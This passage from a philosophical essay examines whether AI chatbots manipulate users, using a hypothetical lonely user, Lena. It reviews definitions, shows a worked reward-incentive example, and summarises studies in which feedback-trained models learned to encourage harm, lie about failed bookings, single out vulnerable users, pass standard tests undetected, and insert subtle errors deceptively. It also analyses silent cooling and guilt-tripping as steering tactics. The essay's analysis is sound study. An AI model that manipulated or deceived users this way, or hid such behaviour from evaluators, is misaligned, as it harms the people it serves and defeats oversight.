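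The label we choose affects how we can explain the wrong. Noggle thinks manipulators fail to respect their targets as rational and moral beings. If the chatbot can't respect or disrespect anyone, that explanation doesn't apply to it. Lena may still have reasoned worse because of what it wrote, and she can object to that without assuming the software has an attitude toward her.

Klenk's account of careless influence is based instead on a lack of care, meaning that a concern to show people reasons doesn't explain how a system influences them. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) applies this account to a customer service application that a company optimises for sales, and concludes that the application may be manipulative even if nobody intended it to be. The lack of care could also be the designer's. A company that wants its users to come back, and doesn't check how its chatbot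 gets them to, comes close to meeting Baron's standard of an aim pursued recklessly. An advantage of this approach is that we don't have to decide whether software has a mind. But it means that if two chatbots sent Lena identical messages, one might be manipulative and the other not, depending on how careful their developers had been.

### Incentive and intent in a trained system

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, an earlier paper than the one on changing preferences, describe possible definitions of manipulation by AI along four axes:

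- *Incentive.* A behaviour has an incentive if it increases the reward, or decreases the loss, that the system receives during training.
- *Intent.* A system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about what that behaviour will do for one of its objectives.
- *Covertness.* This is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
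- *Harm.* On one proposal, an action harms someone if she would have been better off overall without it.

To find incentives, they use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows connect a system's decisions to the things those decisions affect and to its reward. Here is a simplified one for Lena's chatbot, on the assumption that its developer trains it on her ratings:

```
reply tonight ──► rating tonight
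      │
      └──► Lena's state tomorrow ──► rating tomorrow
```

The system has an incentive to control something if a path leads from its actions to its reward through that thing. In this diagram, one such path goes through Lena's state, which includes her mood, beliefs and desires. A system that maximises her total ratings therefore has an incentive to change that state.

Suppose a plain, helpful reply has a 70% chance of a thumbs-up tonight and leaves Lena as she is, so tomorrow's reply also has a 70% chance. A reply implying that nobody else understands her unsettles her, so it has only a 60% chance tonight, but it also makes her more attached to the chatbot, which raises tomorrow's chance to 90%. Over the two evenings, the plain reply leads to 1.4 expected thumbs-ups and the unsettling one to 1.5. Training on both evenings' ratings therefore favours the unsettling reply, while training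 on tonight's rating alone favours the plain one.

Carroll and colleagues describe ways to weaken such incentives. A developer could heavily penalise influence on the user, or train the system as if its replies had no effect on certain parts of the user's state. In the example, the second method would treat tomorrow's chance as 70% whatever the chatbot writes tonight, so the plain reply would score higher, 1.4 to 1.3. Looking only one evening ahead doesn't fully solve the problem, because a reply can change Lena before she rates it.

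An incentive to change someone is not necessarily an incentive to manipulate her. If good advice helps Lena to sleep, and she gives better ratings when she has slept, the system has an incentive to change her by giving good advice. Carroll and colleagues mention systems that choose the order of maths exercises, which would be useless if they had no incentive to change what students believe. An incentive to manipulate also does not guarantee manipulation, because training may never produce that behaviour. And there is a tiny probability that a system with random settings could produce highly manipulative text without any incentive to do so.

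They use intent to separate accidents from systematic behaviour, and stress that the term implies nothing about a system's mind or moral status and doesn't relieve designers of responsibility. One attempt they review to make the idea precise, by Henry Ashton, is modelled on criminal law. In his definition, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. Lena's chatbot could have written something else, and it can read her answer. Whether it benefits depends on how the developer trained it. Foresight is the hardest condition to establish, since nobody can simply look up what a language model expects to happen.

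Another proposal in their review, similar to the test for Joan, treats a system as an agent if it would adapt its behaviour when its actions had different effects. Researchers could retrain a chatbot with users who don't respond to guilt and see whether its guilt-inducing remarks disappear. If they did, that would show that the remarks had depended on their effect, but not that the model plans during a conversation, because the training process could have done all the adapting. A model that switched from guilt to flattery within a conversation after guilt had failed would be better evidence of planning.

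Carroll and colleagues don't settle on a definition of manipulation. Requiring intent would make the definition depend on something that nobody has an agreed way to measure, but leaving it out may count flukes as manipulation. During training, a system sometimes tries a reply more or less at random, and that reply might be covert, harmful and well rewarded. They think it is too lax to call this manipulation unless the system behaves this way consistently.

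Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, had already offered a definition that leaves intent out. A system's message is manipulative if a person responds to it in a way that benefits the system, and she does so for at least one of three reasons:

- the message bypassed her rational deliberation;
- she has adopted a faulty mental state;
- she is under pressure, because the system will impose a cost on her if she doesn't do what it says.

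The requirement of benefit partly replaces a requirement of intent. It excludes mere errors, and we can often check it for a machine because developers know what they trained the system to maximise. Kenton and colleagues admit that the definition is broad. It can include a moving story, a joke that depends on a brief false belief, and pictures of the dangers of smoking. They accept this because, for safety purposes, they would rather know about such influence even when it is harmless.

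The definition may also be too narrow. Suppose the developer of Lena's chatbot paid people to score sample replies, and they gave high scores to those that mentioned family. The chatbot then makes Lena feel guilty, and she phones her sister. Her call brings the system no reward, because the scoring ended before she used it. If benefit means reward, the message isn't manipulative under this definition. A similar problem arises if a model learned guilt trips from novels. Carroll and colleagues make the related point that we have to look at the whole training setup, including the data, and not only at the objective.

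### Manipulative behaviour that nobody asked for

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether training on user feedback alone could produce manipulation. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe and that initially behaved well in nearly all of their scenarios. They used other language models to simulate its conversations with users and the users' ratings. They then trained the model toward the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated ones, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving. The conversations began from about 128,000 opening prompts, covering 28 kinds of situation in four groups.

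| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | Support for something harmful they wanted to do | Encourage violence, theft or drug use |
| Help with bookings | Not hearing that a booking had failed | Say that it had succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice about a risky choice | Conversations in which they made the choice and enjoyed it | Leave out the drawbacks |
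| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Since not every user of a therapy chatbot would reward bad advice, the researchers also tried a version in which only some did. Even when these users made up 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and gave them harmful advice, while treating everyone else appropriately. This happened even when the background information didn't describe them as gullible.

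Adding ordinary safety examples did little to prevent the behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking scenario the trained model stopped lying and instead discouraged people from booking at all. When Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the harmful models often scored no worse than the original. The harm also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

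The experiment shows that a developer can get manipulative behaviour by rewarding something that sounds harmless, such as satisfied users. The researchers never told the model to manipulate anyone, and much of what it learned went against its safety training. The experiment doesn't measure how often this happens in commercial products, because the researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble and gave the simulated users the weaknesses that would cause it. They call the setup for risky choices unrealistic.

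OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 provides less controlled evidence from real users, and we can't tell how much of the flattery came from rewarding the model for their clicks. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) describes misaligned behaviour that emerges when language models compete for audiences, where the reward also depends on how people react.

Rewards aren't the only cause, according to the survey *AI Deception* (2025). Models can also absorb strategies of deception and concealment from their training text, and training can leave them with goals their developers didn't intend. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) discusses tests in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta strategically deceived people across six scenarios, for example by slipping subtle errors into their work, although nobody had trained them to deceive. It infers that capable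 language models in general can deceive in this way. These results concern deception in pursuit of a task and provide little evidence about long emotional conversations. They are relevant to intent because a model that deceives as a means to a goal fits Carroll and colleagues' definition better than one that repeats behavior that ratings reinforced.

### Who the influencer is

If a definition requires intent, we have to decide whose. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that we could attribute intent to an AI system based on its designers' intentions, the product's purpose, the user's intentions, or the foreseeable effects. One of its examples is Replika, a companion chatbot whose maker has described it as offering an "actual emotional connection". This is good evidence of what the company wants users to feel. But on the influencer-centred account, it isn't evidence of manipulation,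 because the company may sincerely think users ought to feel that way.

Suppose Lena uses a chatbot through a wellbeing app that her employer pays for. The app's maker (the operator) tells employers how many users have got back in touch with their families. One evening the chatbot tells Lena that her sister must feel abandoned, and Lena phones her sister out of guilt, though she has done nothing wrong. On the influencer-centred account, whether this is manipulation depends on whether the influencer meant to move Lena away from what the influencer thinks she should believe and feel.

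| Possible influencer | What it thinks Lena should feel | Is it manipulating her? |
|---|---|---|
| The model, if it has views | Guilt, judging by its written reasoning | No |
| The model, if it has no views | Nothing | No |
| The developer | Closer to her family; it never considered guilt | No |
| The operator, which told the chatbot to use guilt | No guilt, since she has done nothing wrong | Yes |
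| The company's revenue goal | Nothing, since a goal has no opinions | No |

On this account, only the operator manipulates Lena, and only because it told the chatbot to make her feel something it believed she shouldn't feel. If the operator had just asked the chatbot to put people back in touch with their families, and the model had used guilt because of its training, Lena would have read the same message but no one would count as her manipulator.

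The first row of the table raises a further difficulty. Williams and colleagues let one of their therapy models reason in writing before it replied. It almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. It was often willing to deceive users for their supposed benefit, which Noggle would count as manipulation for a kind purpose. In other cases, it misread the user's situation so that the harmful advice seemed right. If we took that reasoning at face value, the model would be sincere, and the account would excuse it for the same reason it excuses the sincere racist. Training that rewards harmful replies could thus make a model *less* manipulative on this account, by changing what it appears to think is good for people. Such a model would resemble Egon, who thinks other people should feel whatever suits him.

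We can't be sure that the model has such views, because the reasoning a language model writes down may not be what produces its answer. Williams and colleagues are cautious for this reason. The influencer-centred account was meant to avoid disputes about what people ought to feel by relying on what influencers know about themselves. With a trained model, it may be harder to establish what the influencer thinks than whether Lena has anything to feel guilty about.

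Nyholm suggests treating humans and machines as a team. The developer wants people to rely on their families, the operator wants good figures, and the model writes the message. This describes how the message came about better than picking one of them, but it doesn't solve the problem for the influencer-centred account, because the members of the team may have different ideas about what Lena should feel. Lena might even be on the team herself, if she had asked the chatbot to make her feel guilty until she phoned. She would then be using it on herself, as someone might ask a friend to nag her about going to the gym.

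Baron's standard is easier to apply to the companies. A developer that trains on users' reactions wants them to respond well, so it has an aim. Whether it is reckless depends on what it knows about the risks and what it does about them. In 2021, Kenton and colleagues could only warn that a badly designed training process might reward a system for manipulating people into giving it better feedback. Since the 2024 experiment and the GPT-4o update, a developer that trains on thumbs-ups can no longer call the danger theoretical. It also can't rely on standard tests, which often missed the problem in Williams and colleagues' models. To find the problem, it would have to read what its model writes to the small minority of users who are easiest to influence.

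## Whether steering users toward the developer's idea of their good is manipulation

A developer could take every precaution against accidental manipulation and still train its chatbot to act on the developer's own view of what is good for Lena. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published views of this kind.

### What the companies have written down

In Claude's constitution, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to consider a user's "long-term flourishing" as well as her immediate wants. Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friend adds something to their lives. It should not encourage people to rely on it when that isn't in their interest. Acceptable reliance is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may be happy never to learn how to write it, but the situation is different if she has said she wants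 to get better at programming.

This is a substantive idea of the user's good. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to draw on what people have learned about being a good presence in someone's life. They describe flattery and fostering isolation as corrosive, and encouraging genuine connection as a form of care. But they also describe moralizing and various forms of paternalism (interfering with someone's choices for that person's own good) as disrespectful. So Claude should care whether Lena sees her friends without imposing "its own notion of what is good" on her. They leave Claude to judge how to do both.

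Anthropic's constitution for Claude defines manipulation as trying to influence someone's beliefs or actions "through illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". Legitimate means include evidence, demonstrations, good arguments, and appeals to emotion or self-interest that are accurate and relevant. Techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases are illegitimate. As a rule of thumb, the constitution treats it as a red flag if Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, or expects that they would be upset to find out.

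The definition treats manipulation as bypassing reason and, like other such views, leaves unclear which emotional appeals do so. The word "illegitimate" also builds part of the moral verdict into the definition. The rule of thumb is easier to apply, because it requires only a guess about how Lena would react. Neither makes an exception for influencers who mean well.

OpenAI revised its equivalent document in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* groups the guidance under five values, including "human agency" and "care". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected.

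In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the passage most relevant to Lena. According to that passage, a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgement for the user's, "risking paternalism or worse". The model should still consider how the user might respond to missing information or a chance to reconsider. For instance, if a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that she might regret it. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

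Mowshowitz thinks that OpenAI still relies on principles and rules of action while Anthropic emphasises character, and that the new version widens this difference. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* fits that reading, since it describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. But the two companies are closer in practice than this suggests, since OpenAI also trains its models to encourage real-world connection. Both companies steer people while objecting to models that make up people's minds for them.

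### Four versions of the Lena case

Suppose that Lena's developer sincerely believes she would be better off relying more on her friends and less on its chatbot. It is right about this. Lena herself would like to see more of them, but she has never asked the chatbot for help with that and knows nothing about its training. The developer could have trained the chatbot to act in any of these ways:

- *Open argument.* The chatbot tells Lena that it thinks she should ring a friend, and explains why. It adds that its developer trained it to encourage this.
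- *Silent cooling.* Over three weeks its replies become shorter and flatter, and it stops asking about her day. It doesn't mention the change.
- *Exaggerated risk.* It tells her that people who confide in chatbots usually lose the ability to keep friends. The developer knows that the evidence is much weaker than this.
- *Guilt.* It asks her to imagine how abandoned her friends must feel. The developer doesn't think she has done anything wrong.

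In all four versions, Lena calls a friend and benefits from it. The developer chose each method deliberately, so the question of whose intent counts can be set aside.

| What makes an influence manipulative | Open argument | Silent cooling | Exaggerated risk | Guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It leads her away from what the influencer thinks she should believe and feel (Noggle, 1996) | No | Only if the developer wants her to misread it | Yes | Yes |
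| It uses nonrational means that worsen her deliberation (Hanna) | No | Probably | Doubtful | Yes |
| It is meant to make her fall short of her reasons (Renzo) | No | Disputable | Yes | Yes |
| It is deceptive and against her presumed will (Goodin) | No | Yes, if the silence deceives her | Yes | No, if it implies nothing false |
| It makes her fall short of ideals in ways that are usually bad for her (Barnhill) | No | Yes, if she blames herself | Yes | Yes |
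| It makes too little use of her ability to think (Sunstein) | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| It is hidden (Susser and co-authors) | No | Yes | Yes | No, if she sees the tactic |
| It deceives her or plays on a weakness (Rudinow) | No | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| The influencer doesn't care whether it shows her reasons (Klenk) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It meets enough of a cluster of criteria (Cohen) | Hardly | Largely | Partly, since it is close to a plain lie | Largely |
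| It bypasses her rational agency by illegitimate means (Anthropic) | No | Probably, and it raises the red flag | Yes, and it is also deception | Yes |

No definition counts the open argument as manipulation, although the chatbot could still overdo it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who keeps offering good arguments to a person who is entitled to decide for herself and has made it clear that she doesn't want to hear them. He tries too hard to influence her, but he doesn't seem to manipulate her. The example is a problem for one way of developing Marcia Baron's view that manipulativeness is the vice of trying to influence people too much or in the wrong way. Baron also describes the opposite vice, withholding advice that might help. A chatbot that listened to Lena every evening for a year and never mentioned her friends might have that fault, so its developer can't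 assume that saying nothing is safe.

Exaggerating the risk is lying, which most of the definitions count as manipulation. Hanna's definition is the exception, because Lena may still reason well from a false claim. Only two of the definitions can exclude the guilt trip, because both require manipulation to involve something hidden or false.

### Why the silent version divides the definitions

In the silent version, the chatbot writes nothing false and never asks Lena to do anything. The definitions differ on whether this counts as manipulation, partly because the chatbot could be affecting her in two different ways.

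The cooling might simply make the chatbot worse company. In that case, Lena is responding sensibly to a real change, like someone who stops going to a café because the coffee has got worse. Her beliefs are accurate, and she has less reason to spend her evenings with it. The philosopher Joseph Raz, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, doesn't interfere with a person's options but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". If the chatbot has only become duller, the developer has interfered with one of Lena's options and left her reasoning alone. At most this is situational manipulation, like that of the man who climbed the water tower.

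But the cooling might also work by giving her a false impression. When someone who has listened to us for weeks becomes distant, we look for a reason. Lena may conclude that she has become tedious or said something wrong, and ring a friend because of that mistaken belief. If the developer was relying on her mistake, the cooling is manipulation even on the influencer-centred account, since the developer doesn't share that belief. It would also be manipulation on Noggle's later Mistake Account.

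Alan Strudler proposed a condition that helps to separate these possibilities. He thought that someone manipulates a person if they change that person's behaviour through a chain of events that works "only because the person is unaware of that chain". Suppose the chatbot had told Lena that it was going to keep their evening conversations shorter because it thought she would get more out of talking to people who knew her. If she would still have rung her friend, the secrecy made no difference. If she would have argued, asked for the old tone back or moved to another chatbot, the method worked because she didn't know about it. The second seems more likely for someone who has come to depend on these conversations.

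The announced version is still paternalistic, because the developer is restricting something Lena wants, for her own good. But she can complain or leave. Paternalism and manipulation are therefore separate objections, and a developer can answer one without answering the other.

The developer would also have nothing to explain if the chatbot had been this cool from the first evening. Lena has no general right to a warm chatbot. Her complaint is that the developer let her come to expect warmth and then withdrew it, for a purpose that concerned her, without telling her. People find the silent version harder to judge than a lie, perhaps because each reply is unobjectionable and only someone who can compare three weeks of replies and knows why they changed can see the wrong, if there is one.

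Askell and Carlsmith have a rule that comes close to covering this. If Claude decides to help with a task, it should either help as well as it can or make clear where it isn't doing so, rather than implying that a worse answer is its best. It needn't give its reasons, but it should act as a "transparent conscientious objector". The rule is about tasks, and keeping someone company isn't quite a task, but a model that deliberately became dull while seeming to do its best would break at least the spirit of the rule. It applies less clearly to a company that trains its next model to be less warm with everyone, because that model would be doing its best and the company would have decided to change it outside any conversation.

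### The 2025 dispute over routing

In 2025 users objected when OpenAI routed sensitive conversations to a different model. Such a policy resembles silent cooling if the second model is less warm and nobody tells the user about the switch. Suppose Lena has picked a model because she likes its tone, and the developer sends her saddest messages to a more cautious model to answer them better.

She could object that the routing is paternalistic or that she isn't getting the model she chose. But if the developer isn't trying to make her fonder of her friends or less fond of the chatbot, accounts that require an intention to lead people astray don't count the routing as manipulation. Accounts based on hidden influence fit better if she can't easily tell which model answered. A short label on each rerouted reply would meet this objection without changing the safety policy, though it wouldn't satisfy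 a user who wants to choose the model herself.

### Whether sincerity or publication is a defence

A developer accused of manipulating Lena might answer that it sincerely has her good at heart. On the influencer-centred account, sincerity can be a complete defence, but only if it is sincerity about what Lena should believe and feel. The developer in the four versions is instead sincere about what would make her life go well. It doesn't believe the exaggerated claim about chatbots, and it doesn't think she ought to feel guilty, so its sincerity is no defence in those two versions, even on the account most favourable to influencers.

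A company would have a better defense against the charge of manipulation if it believed its own exaggerations. That is a strange thing to reward, because the company could then protect itself by not reading the research.

A sincere view about people in general can also be wrong about a particular person. Lena's friends might have kept telling her to stay with a partner who treated her badly. Askell and Carlsmith warn that training Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this isn't in the person's interest, might teach Claude that it is the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. A rule always to recommend friends could go wrong in the same way.

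The developer might instead say that its guidance is public, so nobody is being steered in secret. Anthropic has released the constitution for anyone to read and reuse, and OpenAI publishes the Model Spec. Publication is valuable because it lets journalists and researchers criticise the policies and gives companies a reason to avoid policies they would be ashamed of. A developer would probably not announce, for example, that its chatbot will gradually show less interest in lonely users without telling them.

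But publishing a document doesn't make Lena aware of what it says. Askell and Carlsmith wrote the constitution mainly for Claude, and they say they favoured precision over accessibility. They also say Anthropic may use some narrower guidelines in training without publishing them widely, though the constitution's principles should explain them. According to Mowshowitz, the new Model Spec says the model should work what it knows about a user into its replies silently or naturally where possible. This makes for better conversation, but it also makes it harder for the user to see what is shaping the reply.

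The documents describe what the companies want, but their models don't always comply, so a user who had read every document could still be wrong about what her chatbot was doing. *SpecEval* (2025), which evaluates how well models follow their developers' published specifications, reports that significant gaps remain and cites the GPT-4o update of April 2025 as an example. Askell and Carlsmith likewise warn that Claude's behaviour may fall short of the constitution's ideals.

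Publishing the policy would be a better defence if users could also override it. Mowshowitz notes that users can explicitly override the Model Spec's user-level principles. If Lena could tell her chatbot to stop bringing up her friends, and it stopped, she would have some control over the influence as well as a description of it. But she can use that control only if she knows the policy exists, so the chatbot would have to mention it.

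### Nudges and the argument from unavoidable framing

The developer could also argue that a chatbot has to have some tone, and that any tone will influence people. Since no amount of warmth is neutral, the developer might say, the company may as well choose the amount that does Lena the most good.

This argument also appears in the philosophical debate about nudges. A nudge is a deliberate, non-coercive change in how someone presents a choice, meant to lead people to choose better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses two standard examples. A surgeon can tell a patient that an operation has a 90% survival rate or that it has a 10% fatality rate. These are equivalent, but some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree to the operation after hearing the survival rate. A cafeteria manager can put the healthier dishes at eye level, where customers are more likely to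 take them. Defenders of nudges point out that the surgeon has to give one figure first, even if she gives both, and that the manager has to put something at eye level.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80 out of 100 patients would agree to an operation if they heard the survival rate, and 65 would agree if they heard the fatality rate. If everyone who would agree after hearing the fatality rate would also agree after hearing the survival rate, the wording decides the matter for 15 patients. The surgeon can't avoid influencing those 15 through his choice of words, but he can avoid choosing the words because of the decision they will produce.

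The entry answers the defenders with an example. Jones is on his way to a job interview in a subway carriage so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. He deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will be late. Some bumping was unavoidable, but that doesn't excuse this bump. Similarly, people are always subject to some unintended nonrational influence, but that doesn't by itself make it acceptable to use such influence on purpose. Renzo has made a similar argument.

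The story proves less than it may seem to. Jones hurts his rival for his own advantage, while the surgeon is trying to save a life, and this difference probably accounts for much of our reaction. If Jones instead pushed a stranger off the train because he had noticed that she was about to miss her stop, that would seem presumptuous but not outrageous. Jones can also stop aiming, and his bumps will then be accidental, but a surgeon who has read about framing effects can't make himself forget them. Whichever figure he gives first, he will know which way it is likely to push the patient.

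So the reply shows only that unavoidability isn't a sufficient defence. The surgeon still has to justify the wording he chooses, and he may be able to, for example if patients who hear the survival rate understand their odds better. He could also give both figures and ask the patient to explain them in her own words, which would probably reduce the number of people whose choice depends on the wording.

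The argument partly defends Lena's developer. The developer has to set some default tone, just as the cafeteria manager has to put something on the middle shelf, and it can reasonably choose that tone with users' wellbeing in mind. But it doesn't have to make the chatbot cooler over three weeks because Lena has become attached to it. The exaggeration and the guilt trip are also optional. Nor does the argument establish whether the developer may keep the reason for its choice secret.

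The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no consensus about which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative. Nudges that only give people information, or make it easier to understand, seem the safest, although choosing which information to give can also steer people. Nutrition labels, for example, may lead shoppers to think about health rather than taste. If Lena's chatbot lists things she might do in the evening and always includes ringing a friend, it steers her in a similar way. Few people would mind, and she can see the whole list.

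A chatbot can also adapt its nudges to each user, which a cafeteria can't. The cafeteria's shelves are the same for everybody, and a customer who wants the cake can just reach for it. A chatbot can remember what moved Lena last week and try another suggestion if she resists the first, and she can't see the options laid out in front of her. Even someone who is comfortable with the cafeteria could consistently object to this kind of nudge.

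Some philosophers accept that certain nudges are manipulative and argue that they can be justified anyway. This may be the most honest position for a developer to take. The developer would have to admit that it was manipulating Lena, and then show that the benefit was large enough and that no less manipulative method would have worked. With silent cooling, it would struggle to show that no other method would have worked, because the open argument was available.

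### Whether the user would agree on reflection

The most attractive defence is that Lena would approve if she thought about it, because she wants to see more of her friends. The constitution's standard for acceptable reliance already includes reflective endorsement, meaning approval by someone who knows about an influence and has thought it over.

She could be glad to have her friends back and still be furious to learn how it happened, so her approval of the result wouldn't justify the method. The constitution's red flag is useful here because it depends on how she would feel about learning of the influence, not only on how she would feel about the result.

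Predicting that Lena would agree is also different from her agreeing, and the developer's prediction may be biased by what it hopes she will say. The passage about the angry email sensibly gives the prediction a limited role. If the model predicts that Lena will regret her isolation, that is a good reason to raise the subject and let her decide, but not to arrange things so that she never has to decide. If it predicted that she would regret the email, it could tell her so, but it couldn't pretend that the email had failed to send.

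Sometimes we have to guess what someone would want because asking would defeat the purpose, as with the surprise party that Lena's friends planned for her. But the chatbot she talks to in the evenings could ask whether she would like some encouragement to see people. If she says yes, it no longer needs to rely on a guess, and if she says no, the guess was wrong, at least for now. She could even ask the chatbot to become duller whenever she has talked to it every night for a month. If it later did so without telling her, that would be hard to call manipulation, even if she didn't notice, because she had asked for it.

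A user's gratitude afterwards doesn't show whether the steering was manipulation either. Carroll and colleagues' examples showed that a person judging by her final preferences will approve of any influence that wins her over.

Renzo holds that paternalistic manipulation still imposes an end on its target. This could mean that, when the cooling works, Lena rings her friend because the developer decided that she should. The end may be good, and she might even have chosen it herself, but she didn't choose it on this occasion, and the developer acted as though she didn't need to. The benefit to her doesn't remove this complaint, just as better health doesn't settle the argument about the cafeteria.

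The strength of the complaint depends on whether the user already had the goal she is being steered toward. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner but is now tempted to go back, and Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. Irving isn't imposing a goal, since Tonya had already decided to leave, and if anything he is supporting her autonomy. Yet it still seems that he should have helped her in a less manipulative way if he could. Someone who thinks manipulation is wrong only because it undermines autonomy could deny that he should have, or could say that Irving undermined Tonya's autonomy for a moment while strengthening it overall.

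Lena is somewhere between these cases. She would like to see her friends more, but she hasn't decided to do it this month. If she had told the chatbot in January that she would ring somebody every Sunday, and it made her feel guilty when she didn't, Renzo's complaint would be much weaker. The objection to using guilt would remain, but the chatbot could have avoided it by just reminding her what she had said.

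### Commercial motives and scale

The defences so far assume that the developer is acting for Lena's sake, but companies usually have several motives. Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude is central to Anthropic's commercial success, and that this success is central to its mission. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals, alongside preventing serious harm to users.

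These motives can conflict. A company that earns money from subscriptions has a reason to keep Lena talking, so encouraging her to spend her evenings elsewhere is some evidence that it cares about her. But the company also has a reason to avoid being known for a chatbot that a lonely customer couldn't give up. If its chatbot sends her to her friends at the first sign of sadness, the company might be protecting her or itself, and the chatbot's replies could be identical in either case.

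Most of the definitions don't count an influence as manipulative just because its motive is mixed. If the chatbot gives Lena good reasons to ring a friend, they are still good reasons even if a lawyer suggested mentioning them. The motive matters more on Klenk's view, because a company worried about liability may stop caring whether its method shows her any reasons, so long as the records look right. A mixed motive is also evidence that the company may be biased about what is good for her. Werner observed that people's ideas of what is good for others tend to drift toward what is convenient for themselves, and there is no reason to expect companies to be different. Askell and Carlsmith try to limit this by telling Claude not to privilege Anthropic's interests when it decides how to help people. The instruction is sensible, but it can't correct a bias already present in the company's idea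 of what helps.

Such mistakes do more harm at scale. Suppose a developer's policy of encouraging contact with friends and family is good for 90% of lonely users and bad for 10%, perhaps because their families mistreat them. Those would be excellent odds for a single friend giving advice. But with a million lonely users, the policy would harm 100,000 people. It would also help 900,000, and a developer that did nothing would be responsible for failing to help them. The risk to the 10% is a reason to build in ways for the chatbot to discover when it is talking to one of them. Arguing openly does this with almost no extra effort, because Lena can reply that her friends are the problem. If the chatbot just becomes less warm without explaining why, she has no occasion to tell it.

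Askell and Carlsmith also worry that, because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them all toward its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same thing. They are writing mainly about opinions, but ideas of a good life could converge in the same way, even though some people are content with few friends and some cultures put family far ahead of friendship. A million separate friends would give Lena and people like her varied advice, some of it bad, whereas a single developer applies one policy to them all.

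These considerations raise the standard of care we can reasonably demand from the people who write a policy, but they don't make the policy manipulative if it wasn't already.

### The view that much manipulation is harmless

We have assumed so far that manipulating Lena would count against the developer. Some writers reject that assumption. The psychologist David Buss and his colleagues, for example, use "manipulation" more or less as a synonym for influencing someone's behaviour. In this sense the developer obviously manipulates Lena in all four versions, including the open one, but we can't conclude from this whether it should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds nothing incoherent in such a broad use, which may suit the scientific study of behaviour. But we would still need another way to identify the influences that people are complaining about.

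The philosopher Sarah Buss and Cohen both defend a more challenging claim, that even much of what we ordinarily call manipulation is benign. Few of us, for example, would want a courtship in which both people disclosed every motive.

Cohen thinks that manipulation is "not even typically bad" and only seems so because the most extreme examples are bad. Much of it makes life easier, as when someone uses a little charm to calm a nervous guest and get a conversation going. He finds it implausible that manipulation is "bad at its core" because this kind of social lubrication is so important to human cooperation.

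If they are right, a chatbot that puts Lena at ease with a gentle tone may be manipulating her harmlessly, and a developer shouldn't try to remove all such influence from its model. A chatbot with no charm or tact would be unpleasant, and probably less useful to someone who has just been through a break-up. This is a good reason not to assume that an influence is wrong just because it counts as manipulation.

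The comparison with everyday social influence does less to justify steering that the developer doesn't disclose. A party guest can usually guess that her host is being charming, and she will do the same for other people next week. Lovers who keep some of their motives to themselves each take a similar risk. These practices are tolerable largely because they are mutual and everyone roughly knows about them. Lena has confided in the developer's chatbot for weeks, but the developer has told her very little about what it wants for her. She also can't make it feel guilty or grow cool toward it in a way that it would notice. To accept its influence as people accept tact from their friends, she at least needs to know that the influence is there.

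## When shaping a user's emotions is manipulation

Tact and charm work on people's feelings, and so do many kinds of influence that nobody resents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions graphic warnings about smoking or texting while driving, which aren't obviously manipulative even when they tell people nothing new. It also gives the example of the Golden Rule, the principle that we should treat others as we would like to be treated. Suppose Lena is about to send her sister a cruel message, and a friend asks how she would feel if she received it. The friend is appealing to Lena's feelings more than telling her anything new, but it would be odd to call the question manipulative.

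In *The Persuasive Use of Emotions*, Dow says it seems right both that persuasion should convince people on grounds that help to justify what the speaker proposes and that it doesn't have to be dispassionate. Both can be true only if an emotional appeal can itself help to justify a conclusion. The friend's question plausibly does, since the hurt that Lena imagines is a reason not to send the message. So does a picture of diseased lungs that gets a smoker to take the danger seriously. A photograph of an unrelated weeping child might put just as many people off smoking, but it would give them no reason to stop.

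### Emotions that fit the situation

The main proposal for separating acceptable emotional appeals from manipulative ones is that an emotion should fit the situation in kind and strength. This was Noggle's ideal for the emotional "lever", but people who reject the rest of his account can accept it. Fear fits danger, guilt fits having done something wrong, and grief fits a loss. If Lena's sister forgets to ring, annoyance may fit, but rage doesn't. On this proposal, someone manipulates Lena by trying to make her feel an emotion that doesn't fit the situation, or one that is too strong or too weak for it.

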